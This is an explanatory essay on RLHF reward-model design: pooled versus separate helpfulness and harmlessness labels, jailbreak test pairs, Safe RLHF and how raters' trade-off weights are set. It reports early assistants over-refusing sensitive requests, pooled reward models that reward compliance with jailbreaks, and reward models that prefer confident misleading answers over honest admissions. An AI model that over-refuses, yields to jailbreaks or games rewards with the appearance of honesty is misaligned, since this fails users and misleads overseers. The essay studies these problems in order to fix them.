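To see whether pooling causes problems in practice, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons, using a small version of Meta's Llama 2. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, requests designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. They also checked how often each model picked the response that Anthropic's raters had called more helpful.

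The researchers' first attempt did not show the effect they were looking for. Anthropic's helpfulness raters had mostly made ordinary requests, and its red-teaming raters had mostly made provocative ones. A model trained on both could tell from the kind of request which standard to apply, so the criterion wasn't really hidden.

The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons under the opposite criterion. It judged which response to a provocative request was more helpful, for example. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original rater, it gave the same answer 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its raters. The results after relabelling were:

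| Training data | Higher score for the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model was worse at judging helpfulness than the helpfulness model and far easier to fool than the harmlessness model. An assistant trained on its scores would have an incentive to comply with about a quarter of these jailbreaks. The researchers measured only this incentive. They did not train such an assistant, so its behaviour is untested.

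The experiment tests the theory well, but it probably overstates the danger of pooling Anthropic's original data, because the problem appeared only after the researchers made the criterion impossible to guess. They also didn't test the obvious alternative of combining the two separate models, which would have shown how useful the labels are.

Training a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each response can partly substitute for labels. A response that does well under one criterion and badly under the other should get a wide range. One jailbreak was a request for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The ordinary pooled model scored the harmful article above the refusal. A model that estimated ranges also gave the article a higher average score, but the article's range was so wide that its low end fell below the low end of the refusal's range.

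Ranking responses by the low end of the range (the bottom 1%) cut the share of pairs in which the harmful response scored higher from 25.1% to 13.4% in one version and 20.3% in another. Accuracy on helpfulness was about 66% in both. With 187 pairs, the drop to 13.4% is clear, but the drop to 20.3% could be due to chance. A developer who has lost the labels can therefore recover some of the information they contained, though the harmlessness model did much better, at 3.7%.

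The ranges also gave a rough measure of how much the hidden criterion mattered. In one version, differences between the responses explained 89% of the variation in estimated scores for helpfulness data and 77% for harmlessness data, but only 53% for the pooled data. A developer could calculate the same figure for her overall votes, and a low value would suggest that raters were using different criteria or making a lot of mistakes.

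### When the request gives the criterion away

Bai and colleagues had already trained reward models of several sizes on mixtures of the original data. Each model saw 42,000 comparisons, and the share about helpfulness varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Models trained on only one kind of comparison did significantly worse than chance on the other. When the better response is a refusal, a model that has learned to reward compliance will usually choose the wrong one.

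Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons could do well at both. Bai and colleagues suggest that such a model may in effect classify the request first and then score the response by the appropriate standard. Larger models did this better. When they increased the weight on harmlessness comparisons from 1 to 10, the smallest model's accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% and the largest model's by only 1.5%.

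The harmlessness model of Siththaranjan's group scored 49.5% on helpfulness, which is no worse than guessing. The relabelling may explain the difference, because their model was also trained on harmlessness judgments of ordinary requests, where the safer response is often no less helpful. The conflict that Anthropic measured may therefore come partly from the requests as well as from the two qualities.

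In real data, the q from the worked example varies by request. About 69% of the comparisons in Anthropic's main dataset concerned helpfulness, so F would win if q were the same for every request. But nearly all the comparisons on provocative requests concerned harmlessness. So q is close to 0 for a burglary plan, where the refusal should win, and close to 1 for a week of meals. Pooling does little damage in these clear cases. The lock-picking request is harder because either group of raters could have made it.

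Anthropic's early assistants behaved as though q were too low on borderline requests. Many responded to anything remotely sensitive in the same exaggerated way, such as by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Refusing is easier to learn than being helpful, and it already scores very well on provocative requests. They partly fixed the problem by training the assistant on a larger share of helpfulness requests.

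They would have preferred a response closer to S, which explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. They called an assistant that could do this a "hostage negotiator". But their red-teaming raters had picked the more harmful response at each turn of the conversation, so after the first turn the data contained few good replies to harmful requests. Labels could not have fixed this, because a reward model can't learn to recognize S from comparisons that don't include it.

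A reward model can also fail to learn a quality that the question names. Anthropic asked its helpfulness raters for the more "helpful and honest" response, but they often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. The researchers later tested their reward models on comparisons written by hand. The largest model was right 86% of the time, but it was confidently wrong in three cases, each time scoring a thorough, misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. The worst case was a question about how American presidential elections work, where the model strongly favoured a detailed answer that gave the wrong number of electoral votes needed to win.

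The reward models may have been less reliable here because people wrote these responses, while those in the training data were machine-written. Even so, a developer who asks raters about honesty and finds that they rarely check facts should expect a model that rewards the appearance of honesty.

### Two models and a limit on harm

Dai and colleagues avoided pooling by training the separate reward and cost models described earlier. They cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of a simpler approach, in which developers train a separate model for each quality and adjust the weights between them by hand. Safe RLHF adjusts the weight λ automatically during training.

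For the cost model, the researchers added a penalty for each response's safety label to the usual Bradley-Terry penalty for each comparison:

label penalty = ln(1 + e^(−s × cost))

Here s is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. For a response that raters labelled unsafe, the penalty is 0.13 at a cost of 2 and 2.13 at a cost of −2. Dai and colleagues interpret the label as a comparison with an imaginary response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is 0. The label records whether the actual response is more or less harmful than the imaginary one.

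In the first round of training, the reward model correctly predicted 78% of the helpfulness comparisons in the test data, and the cost model predicted 74% of the harmlessness comparisons. Disagreements among the raters limit a model to about 81% and 79%, so both models came close to those limits. The cost model also correctly classified 96% of responses as safe or unsafe in that round, and about 85% in the two later rounds.

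Safe RLHF limits only the average cost, which is weaker than limiting the cost of every response. In the lock-picking example, suppose F, S and R have helpfulness 2, 1 and 0 and costs 1, 0 and −1. If no response may have a cost above 0, F is ruled out and S is the most helpful response left.

But an assistant that gives F half the time and R otherwise has an average helpfulness of 1 and an average cost of 0, the same as one that always gives S. A limit on average cost favours S only if S is better than this mixture, for example with a helpfulness of 1.5. Separate labels make it possible to look for a good compromise, but they don't guarantee that training will find one.

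The training program divides the combined signal, reward − λ × cost, by 1 + λ, so cost has half the weight when λ is 1 and three quarters when λ is 3. Over three rounds, the share of the assistant's responses that raters flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. That is a large improvement, but the researchers also added new red-teaming requests from the second round on and did not put an assistant trained on overall votes through the same three rounds.

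### Overall labels against separate labels

*PKU-SafeRLHF* provides the most direct comparison, since its raters gave both overall and separate preferences on the same pairs. Ji and colleagues used each kind of label to train three small assistants (Alpaca1, Alpaca2 and Alpaca3) and measured how often the trained version beat the original. They also trained each assistant on separate labels from the older BeaverTails dataset.

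| Assistant and quality | Overall labels | Separate labels | Separate labels, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1, helpfulness | 81.4% | 87.3% | 76.8% |
| Alpaca2, helpfulness | 84.3% | 87.4% | 78.7% |
| Alpaca3, helpfulness | 82.5% | 87.8% | 74.9% |
| Alpaca1, harmlessness | 86.1% | 86.5% | 83.7% |
| Alpaca2, harmlessness | 88.6% | 94.0% | 63.8% |
| Alpaca3, harmlessness | 86.8% | 92.5% | 77.1% |

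Within the new dataset, separate labels did better in all six comparisons. The average gain was nearly 5 percentage points in helpfulness and nearly 4 in harmlessness, though Alpaca1 gained almost nothing in harmlessness. Ji and colleagues don't say who judged the responses or how many requests they used. If they used 500, a gap of 5 points would be a little over two standard errors, so the consistency across the six comparisons is more convincing than any single result.

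But the assistants also differed in how they were trained. For those with overall labels, Ji and colleagues used standard proximal policy optimization (PPO) to maximize one reward. For the others, they used PPO-Lagrange, a variant that adds a cost weighted by a changing λ. Most of the listed settings, such as the learning rates and the number of passes through the data, were the same, but the results still can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the training method.

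The assistants trained with separate labels also had more information about each pair, with two comparisons and two safety labels, while the others had one overall vote. A developer with a fixed budget could have bought overall votes on more pairs instead.

Ji and colleagues describe a cost model that learns from both comparisons and safety labels, but the formula they print contains only the safety labels. This is probably a mistake, since they later refer to a ranking loss. If the formula is accurate, the cost model learned only from the safety labels, and the answers to "Which response is less harmful?" played no part in its training.

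The experiment also didn't test what happens when raters don't know which qualities a comparison tests. The same annotators gave both kinds of preference and could see safety labels and GPT-4's analysis, so they had already been thinking about helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters who knew less might have given noisier votes, or might have noticed qualities that the guidelines left out.

### How much the labels explain

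The original Safe RLHF experiments help to separate the labels from the training method, because Dai and colleagues trained three kinds of assistant on the responses from their first round:

| Assistant | Labels | Weight on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | Overall votes | Implicit in the votes |
| Fixed weight | Separate rankings and safety labels | Constant, one of seven values |
| Safe RLHF | Separate rankings and safety labels | Changes during training |

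The fixed-weight assistants and Safe RLHF used the same labels, so any difference between them comes from the training method. Weights of 5 or more, or of 0.5 or less, improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but Dai and colleagues report that they still produced smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. Some of the advantage of separate labels in *PKU-SafeRLHF* therefore probably comes from the training method.

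The researchers tried no weight between 2 and 5, so they may have missed a better one. They had GPT-4 judge the results, with instructions that listed the 14 kinds of harm raters had used to label the training data. For harmlessness, they also instructed it to look for more helpful information once a response was safe. These instructions would favour the balance that Safe RLHF aims for.

Comparing ordinary RLHF with the fixed-weight assistants would isolate the effect of the labels, but in their discussion Dai and colleagues compare each of these only with Safe RLHF. They report that training on overall votes notably improved helpfulness but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. The votes could have carried less information about harm, or the raters could equally have cared less about harm than the researchers did. In the second case, a fixed-weight assistant with a low weight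 on harmlessness would have behaved much the same.

The separate labels have added information if some fixed weight makes an assistant both more helpful and safer than training on overall votes does. If every fixed weight that improves safety also reduces helpfulness, the labels have only let the researchers choose a different compromise between the two. Even a clear win for the fixed-weight assistants would not show how much naming the dimension helped, because those assistants also had the safety labels.

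Dai and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the comparisons in another experiment, where they replaced the cost model with the output of a plain safety classifier, which sorts responses into safe and unsafe but learns nothing from comparisons. Harmlessness improved much less. This suggests that asking which of two responses is more harmful gave the model information that the safety labels did not, such as which of two unsafe answers was worse. Of these experiments, this one provides the best evidence that answers to a named question are useful in training, though it doesn't show that they are more useful than overall votes.

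The BeaverTails results suggest that something else matters more than the choice between overall and separate labels. Assistants trained on BeaverTails's separate labels with the more elaborate training method did worse on both qualities than assistants trained on the new dataset's overall votes. The gap in harmlessness was 2.4 points for Alpaca1, 24.8 for Alpaca2 and 9.7 for Alpaca3.

The source of the responses may partly explain this. BeaverTails contains answers from only the oldest of the three assistants, which had the smallest gap, while the new dataset has answers from all three. A reward model trained on one assistant's responses may score another's inaccurately. The newer labels were also more consistent. Whichever question a developer asks raters, she probably needs them to compare responses from the assistant she is about to train.

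## Who decides how much each dimension counts

A developer who has raters' separate answers about helpfulness and harmlessness still needs a trade-off weight to decide which of the two lock-picking responses her assistant should give. She can choose the weight herself, write it into the raters' instructions, or infer it from the raters' overall choices. These methods overlap, and outsiders often can't tell whose weights an assistant has ended up with.

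### Weights the developer sets

Dai and colleagues set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness openly, as a limit on average harm. In other methods, the balance is harder to see. For example, Bai and colleagues changed it without stating a weight when they trained their assistant on a larger share of helpfulness requests.

A developer can even leave the choice to a benchmark. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the NVIDIA dataset that preceded HelpSteer3-Preference and a reward model that gave each response five scores, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers tried weighting each score from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million combinations, and looked for the one that did best on RewardBench, a public test of reward models with 2,985 comparisons. In effect, the people who built RewardBench, rather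 than the NVIDIA researchers, decided how much correctness should count against brevity. GPT-4 also influenced the weights, because it had supplied some of the benchmark's correct answers.

The weights in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, are easy to overlook. GPT-4 scored four responses to each of 64,000 requests on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. To make a simpler version for training, other developers averaged the four scores, labelled the response with the highest average "chosen", and picked one of the other three at random as "rejected". *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) puts the training set at about 61,100 pairs. Averaging gave each quality a weight of one quarter and gave harmlessness no weight of its own, but the pairs show only which response was chosen and which was rejected.

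*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study of these labels, used reward models to rescore 500 of the pairs. Two general-purpose models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer trained on the BeaverTails safety data agreed on only 45.2%. The safety scorer and one of the general-purpose models both belong to ArmoRM, a system that scores several qualities and then blends them, so agreement with the labels depended heavily on which score was used. The researchers conclude that the labels reflect one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, not a universal standard of quality.

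The labels came from an AI, so the study can't show how human raters weigh safety. The 45.2% agreement rate is also less striking than it looks, because a safety scorer would agree with the labels about half the time by chance if safety had no bearing on most pairs. A direct conflict in one pair out of ten would lower that to 45%, and with 500 pairs the true rate could be close to 50%. An unrelated bias in the scorer, such as favouring short replies, could also have lowered the rate. The way the labels were made is still reason enough for concern, because an unscored quality can affect an average only through the scored ones.

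### Weights in the instructions

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT show that a developer can decide a lot before raters compare any responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a form on which raters scored each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality, answered yes-or-no questions about faults such as harmful advice, and then ranked all the responses. OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings.

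The researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They were still working out how to train the model to refuse, and worried that it might start refusing innocent requests. They acknowledged that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm.

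Under an exception in the evaluation instructions, raters were to prefer the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine, law or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from someone trying to help them with the task.

Under the training instructions, a rater should choose the full answer about picking locks. Under the evaluation instructions, she should choose the refusal unless she thinks the extra harm is slight. The painkiller question is medical, so the exception can't apply, and she should choose the referral if she considers the dose riskier, however helpful the dose is. No single trade-off weight describes this rule, because harm counts for more in some subjects than in others. Raters must also decide for themselves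 what "much" and "slightly" mean.

NVIDIA's guidelines for its overall question were stricter about order. Raters had to consider instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and settle conflicts in favour of whichever came earlier. If all else was equal, they were to prefer the shorter response. They also had to rate a correct answer "much better" than an incorrect one, but a response with a minor advantage in formatting only "slightly better". In the researchers' most successful training formula, a "much better" vote counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one, so the guidelines also influenced how much each preference counted in training.

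D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that developers normally tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out or merge the raters' disagreements. The paper compares RLHF to content moderation as well as to survey research, because the instructions help determine what the assistant may write. After reading OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards, D'Alonzo and her co-authors concluded that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge whose values an assistant reflects.

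If they are right, the choice between overall and named questions matters less than it seems. NVIDIA's raters answered an overall question, but they were supposed to apply the company's order of priorities.

But instructions don't fully determine raters' choices. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, although the researchers had selected them partly for agreeing with the research team. The overall choices of NVIDIA's raters had a weighted kappa of just 0.489 before cleaning. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined the helpfulness scores for the same NVIDIA responses and found that in 24% of pairs, raters favoured opposite responses, at least one of them by a clear margin. Some of this disagreement is noise, but raters evidently had room to apply their own weights.

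The researchers removed much of that room when they cleaned the data. They discarded outlying answers, as they later did for HelpSteer3-Preference, and dropped pairs whose average rating was near zero. Kappa rose to 0.878. This cleaning improved the labels if raters had disagreed out of carelessness, but if they had different priorities, it removed the pairs that would have shown that difference.

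### Asking for the parts and the whole

A developer can avoid choosing the weights, at least at first, by asking raters to judge each named dimension and to make an overall choice, then estimating how they combine the dimensions. Asking both questions keeps the main advantage of each.

Suppose raters answer all three questions about the lock-picking pair, with the results used earlier. The instructions lead by 2.2 on helpfulness, the refusal leads by 1.4 on harmlessness, and the overall vote of 55 to 45 gives the instructions a lead of 0.2. She can solve for the weight:

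w = (2.2 − 0.2) / 1.4 ≈ 1.4

The painkiller pair had the same results on the named dimensions, but its overall vote was 60 to 40. That is a lead of 0.4, which gives a weight of about 1.3. With many such pairs, she can check whether one weight fits them all or whether raters care more about harm in medicine than in home repairs. If no weight fits, the raters may be responding to a quality she forgot to name. If she decides to overrule them, for example for a service used by teenagers, she can state how much her weight differs from theirs.

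MultiPref allows this because its raters judged three named qualities and gave an overall preference. According to *ResponseRank*, 227 people took part, and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowd workers judged each pair.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, used these answers to test how well judgments of named qualities predict overall ones. They applied a cautious rule that picks a response only if it is at least as good on all three qualities and better on at least one. Applied to a rater's own judgments of the qualities, the rule contradicted her overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). Applied to the average of the other three raters' judgments, it contradicted her choice in 780 of the same cases (28.8%). The gap was similar when they used one other rater instead of the average.

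The first figure is encouraging, but it may partly reflect a wish to be consistent, since the same rater gave all the answers about a pair. In all the cases behind the second figure, the rater's own judgments and the other raters' average each favored a response that they put at least level in every respect, so no trade-off weight could have changed either verdict. These raters disagreed about which response was more helpful, truthful or harmless.

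For the same reason, only conflict pairs can be used to estimate weights, and raters seldom reported a conflict. Pan and colleagues looked for up to four earlier conflict pairs from each of 80 raters and found 180 of a possible 320. They used each rater's choices to rule out weights. For instance, if a rater chose a response that was clearly more helpful but slightly more harmful, they discarded every weight on harm large enough to reverse that choice. They then predicted her choice on a later pair only when all the remaining weights implied the same choice.

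This method decided 110 conflict pairs that the cautious rule had left open. The rater had an overall preference on 106 of them, and the method got 16 of those (15%) wrong. That is much better than guessing, even though the researchers knew little about each rater, but far worse than the error rate on pairs without a conflict. For two raters, no set of weights fitted even the few choices they made. These raters may have been inconsistent or followed a rule that weights can't express, such as never accepting an answer that could kill someone.

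### How much safety counted

Pan and colleagues also analysed HUMAINE, a larger dataset in which people picked an overall winner between AI systems and compared them on four criteria: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and a combined category of trust, ethics and safety. The cautious rule decided 78% of 30,425 comparisons and contradicted the overall winner in 0.9% of those where people had picked one.

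The researchers then assumed that each criterion has a weight between 20% and 40%, so any three criteria together outweigh the fourth. This settled another 756 comparisons. The overall winner contradicted the majority of criteria in only 3.9% of cases.

People may have given trust and safety somewhat more weight than the other three criteria, judging by totals that Pan and colleagues report but don't compare. When trust and safety stood alone against the other three, people sided with it in 14 of 225 comparisons (6.2%). When one of the other criteria stood alone, they sided with it in 14 of 498 (2.8%). The difference is only about two standard errors, and safety still almost always lost when it stood alone.

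This may be sensible if few of the conversations carried real danger, since a slightly less trustworthy tone shouldn't outweigh a much better answer. But a developer who applied weights from these votes to requests about burglary or overdoses could get an assistant that hardly anyone wants, including the people who voted. To set weights for those requests, she would need votes on conflict pairs that involve serious harm.

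### Which labels trained the better reward model

*HelpSteer2-Preference* provides both kinds of label for the same responses, so they can be compared. Three to five raters judged each pair. They first scored each response from 0 to 4 on the five qualities, then made an overall choice and explained it. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the overall choice, so it accounted for about 81% of the variation in that choice.

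A helpfulness score that covers everything a user might want is already almost an overall judgment. The overall choice still added some detail, because raters leaned towards one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench:

| Labels | Score |
|---|---|
| All five named scores | 92.4 |
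| Helpfulness score only | 93.0 |
| Overall choices only | 91.5 to 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then overall choices | 92.7 to 93.7 |

The ranges come from different ways of using the strength of each preference. A further adjustment raised the best score to 94.1. Neither kind of label clearly beat the other, and the researchers conclude that the format matters less than making full use of the information in it. The combination did best, which supports collecting both, but its lead was only 0.7 points. The researchers used RewardBench to choose between versions of each model, so all the scores are probably a little too high.

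The four extra scores did not improve the result, even with weights tuned to the test. A developer who only wants a high benchmark score therefore has a reason not to pay for them. They are more useful to a developer who wants to know why her model prefers long answers. The comparison can't show whether raters should know which quality a pair tests, because every rater had scored all five qualities before making the overall choice.

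### One rater or separate groups

Each additional question costs money, so with a fixed budget it means fewer pairs or fewer raters per pair. NVIDIA's raters gave ten scores, a choice and a written explanation for each pair, and NVIDIA aimed for at least three raters per pair. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeller each, because OpenAI wanted to save money.

A developer can save some of the cost by asking the overall question only about conflict pairs, since the named answers nearly always predict the overall choice on other pairs. If her data resembled HUMAINE, the cautious rule would leave about 2,200 of every 10,000 pairs undecided, and she could skip the overall question on the rest. The form shouldn't show the extra question whenever a rater reports a conflict, though, because raters paid by the pair would soon learn that reporting a conflict means more work.

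She could send the undecided pairs to different raters instead. This also prevents the order effects that can arise when one person answers both questions, but it makes the weights harder to estimate. With 100 people answering each question about the lock-picking pair, the estimated weight of 1.4 has a standard error of about 0.4, so she couldn't distinguish it from the 1.3 for the painkiller pair and would need to combine many pairs. The 28.8% in MultiPref is a reason not to use one group's named judgments to predict another person's vote, but it matters less for estimating an average.

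Separate groups also can't show whether raters share the same weights. A weight of 1.4 could be every rater's weight, or the average of people who care only about burglars and people who care only about forgetful householders. To find out, she needs the same people to answer all three questions. A reasonable compromise is to use separate groups for most of the data and have a smaller group answer all three, starting with the overall question.

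Whichever design she chooses, the result describes how a particular group of raters chose under particular instructions. If NVIDIA estimated weights from its raters' overall choices, it would partly recover the order of priorities in its own guidelines. If she adopts the estimated weights, she is still deciding to let these raters determine how much each dimension counts.

### What the raters are there to do

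Whether raters should decide how much each dimension counts depends on why the designers asked them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, so that their decision counts because of who they are, as a jury's or a legislature's does.

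Coyne puts InstructGPT in the first category. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they selected raters partly for agreeing with them, using an informal cut-off of 75% agreement. He puts Anthropic's early work in the second, because the researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" themselves and did not filter them by agreement. But they also discussed hard cases with raters in a chat channel, which made the raters' judgments less independent.

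Coyne applies these roles to how developers choose, instruct and check raters. They also lead to different conclusions about disclosure:

| Raters' role | The dimension | The expected answer | How the answers will be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | Define it, with examples | Disclose it | Disclose it if it helps |
| Give evidence about facts | Define it | Hide it | Little reason to stress it |
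| Give evidence about preferences | Name it, but define it loosely | Hide it | Avoid stressing it |
| Exercise authority | Explain what is at stake | Hide it | Disclose it fully |

If raters are supposed to extend the developer's judgment, a rater who works out what the developer wants and answers accordingly is doing the job well. The demand effect is then a problem only when raters guess wrong, and the remedy is to tell them more, including how much weight to give each dimension. Coyne's example of a suitable question is "Which best fits company policy?"

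A rater judging a fact, such as whether a dose exceeds the daily maximum, should be told exactly what to judge but not which answer the developer hopes for, like a blinded assessor in a medical trial. A detailed definition does more harm when the developer wants to measure people's preferences, because it replaces the rater's own opinion. Reminding raters that their answers will train an AI may also distort their opinions, judging by the players who turned down unfair offers. A developer shouldn't deceive raters about how their answers will be used, but doesn't need to mention it on every screen.

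Raters need the most disclosure when they have the authority to decide how an assistant should behave, because they can't decide sensibly if they think they are only reporting their own tastes. Coyne suggests asking them whether the system should be able to produce a response at all, or having them weigh helpfulness against harm as representatives of their community.

But a developer can't create this authority just by rewording the question. According to Coyne, the raters must be a random or representative group, and the developer must agree to be bound by their decision. InstructGPT's roughly 40 raters met neither condition, and its researchers said the raters were not representative. A developer also can't claim that raters have authority while rejecting those who disagree with her. Coyne warns that companies might advertise their raters' independence while keeping control, and so appear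 to share responsibility for any harm.

He recommends dividing the work by dimension and giving raters whichever role suits each one. He acknowledges that this leaves the weights undecided, and suggests asking again whether designers should decide, raters should provide evidence, or raters should have authority. In his view, evidence is the wrong model where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the question. Trade-offs between help and harm often seem to meet that description. In such cases, estimated weights can inform a decision but can't justify it by themselves.

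For the painkiller question, what raters are told could depend on their task. People with medical knowledge could first check the dose. They would be told what they were checking but not which response the developer preferred. A representative group could then see both responses and the medical verdict, learn that their votes will determine what the assistant does, and choose between the dose and the referral. The company could decide the tone of the answer.
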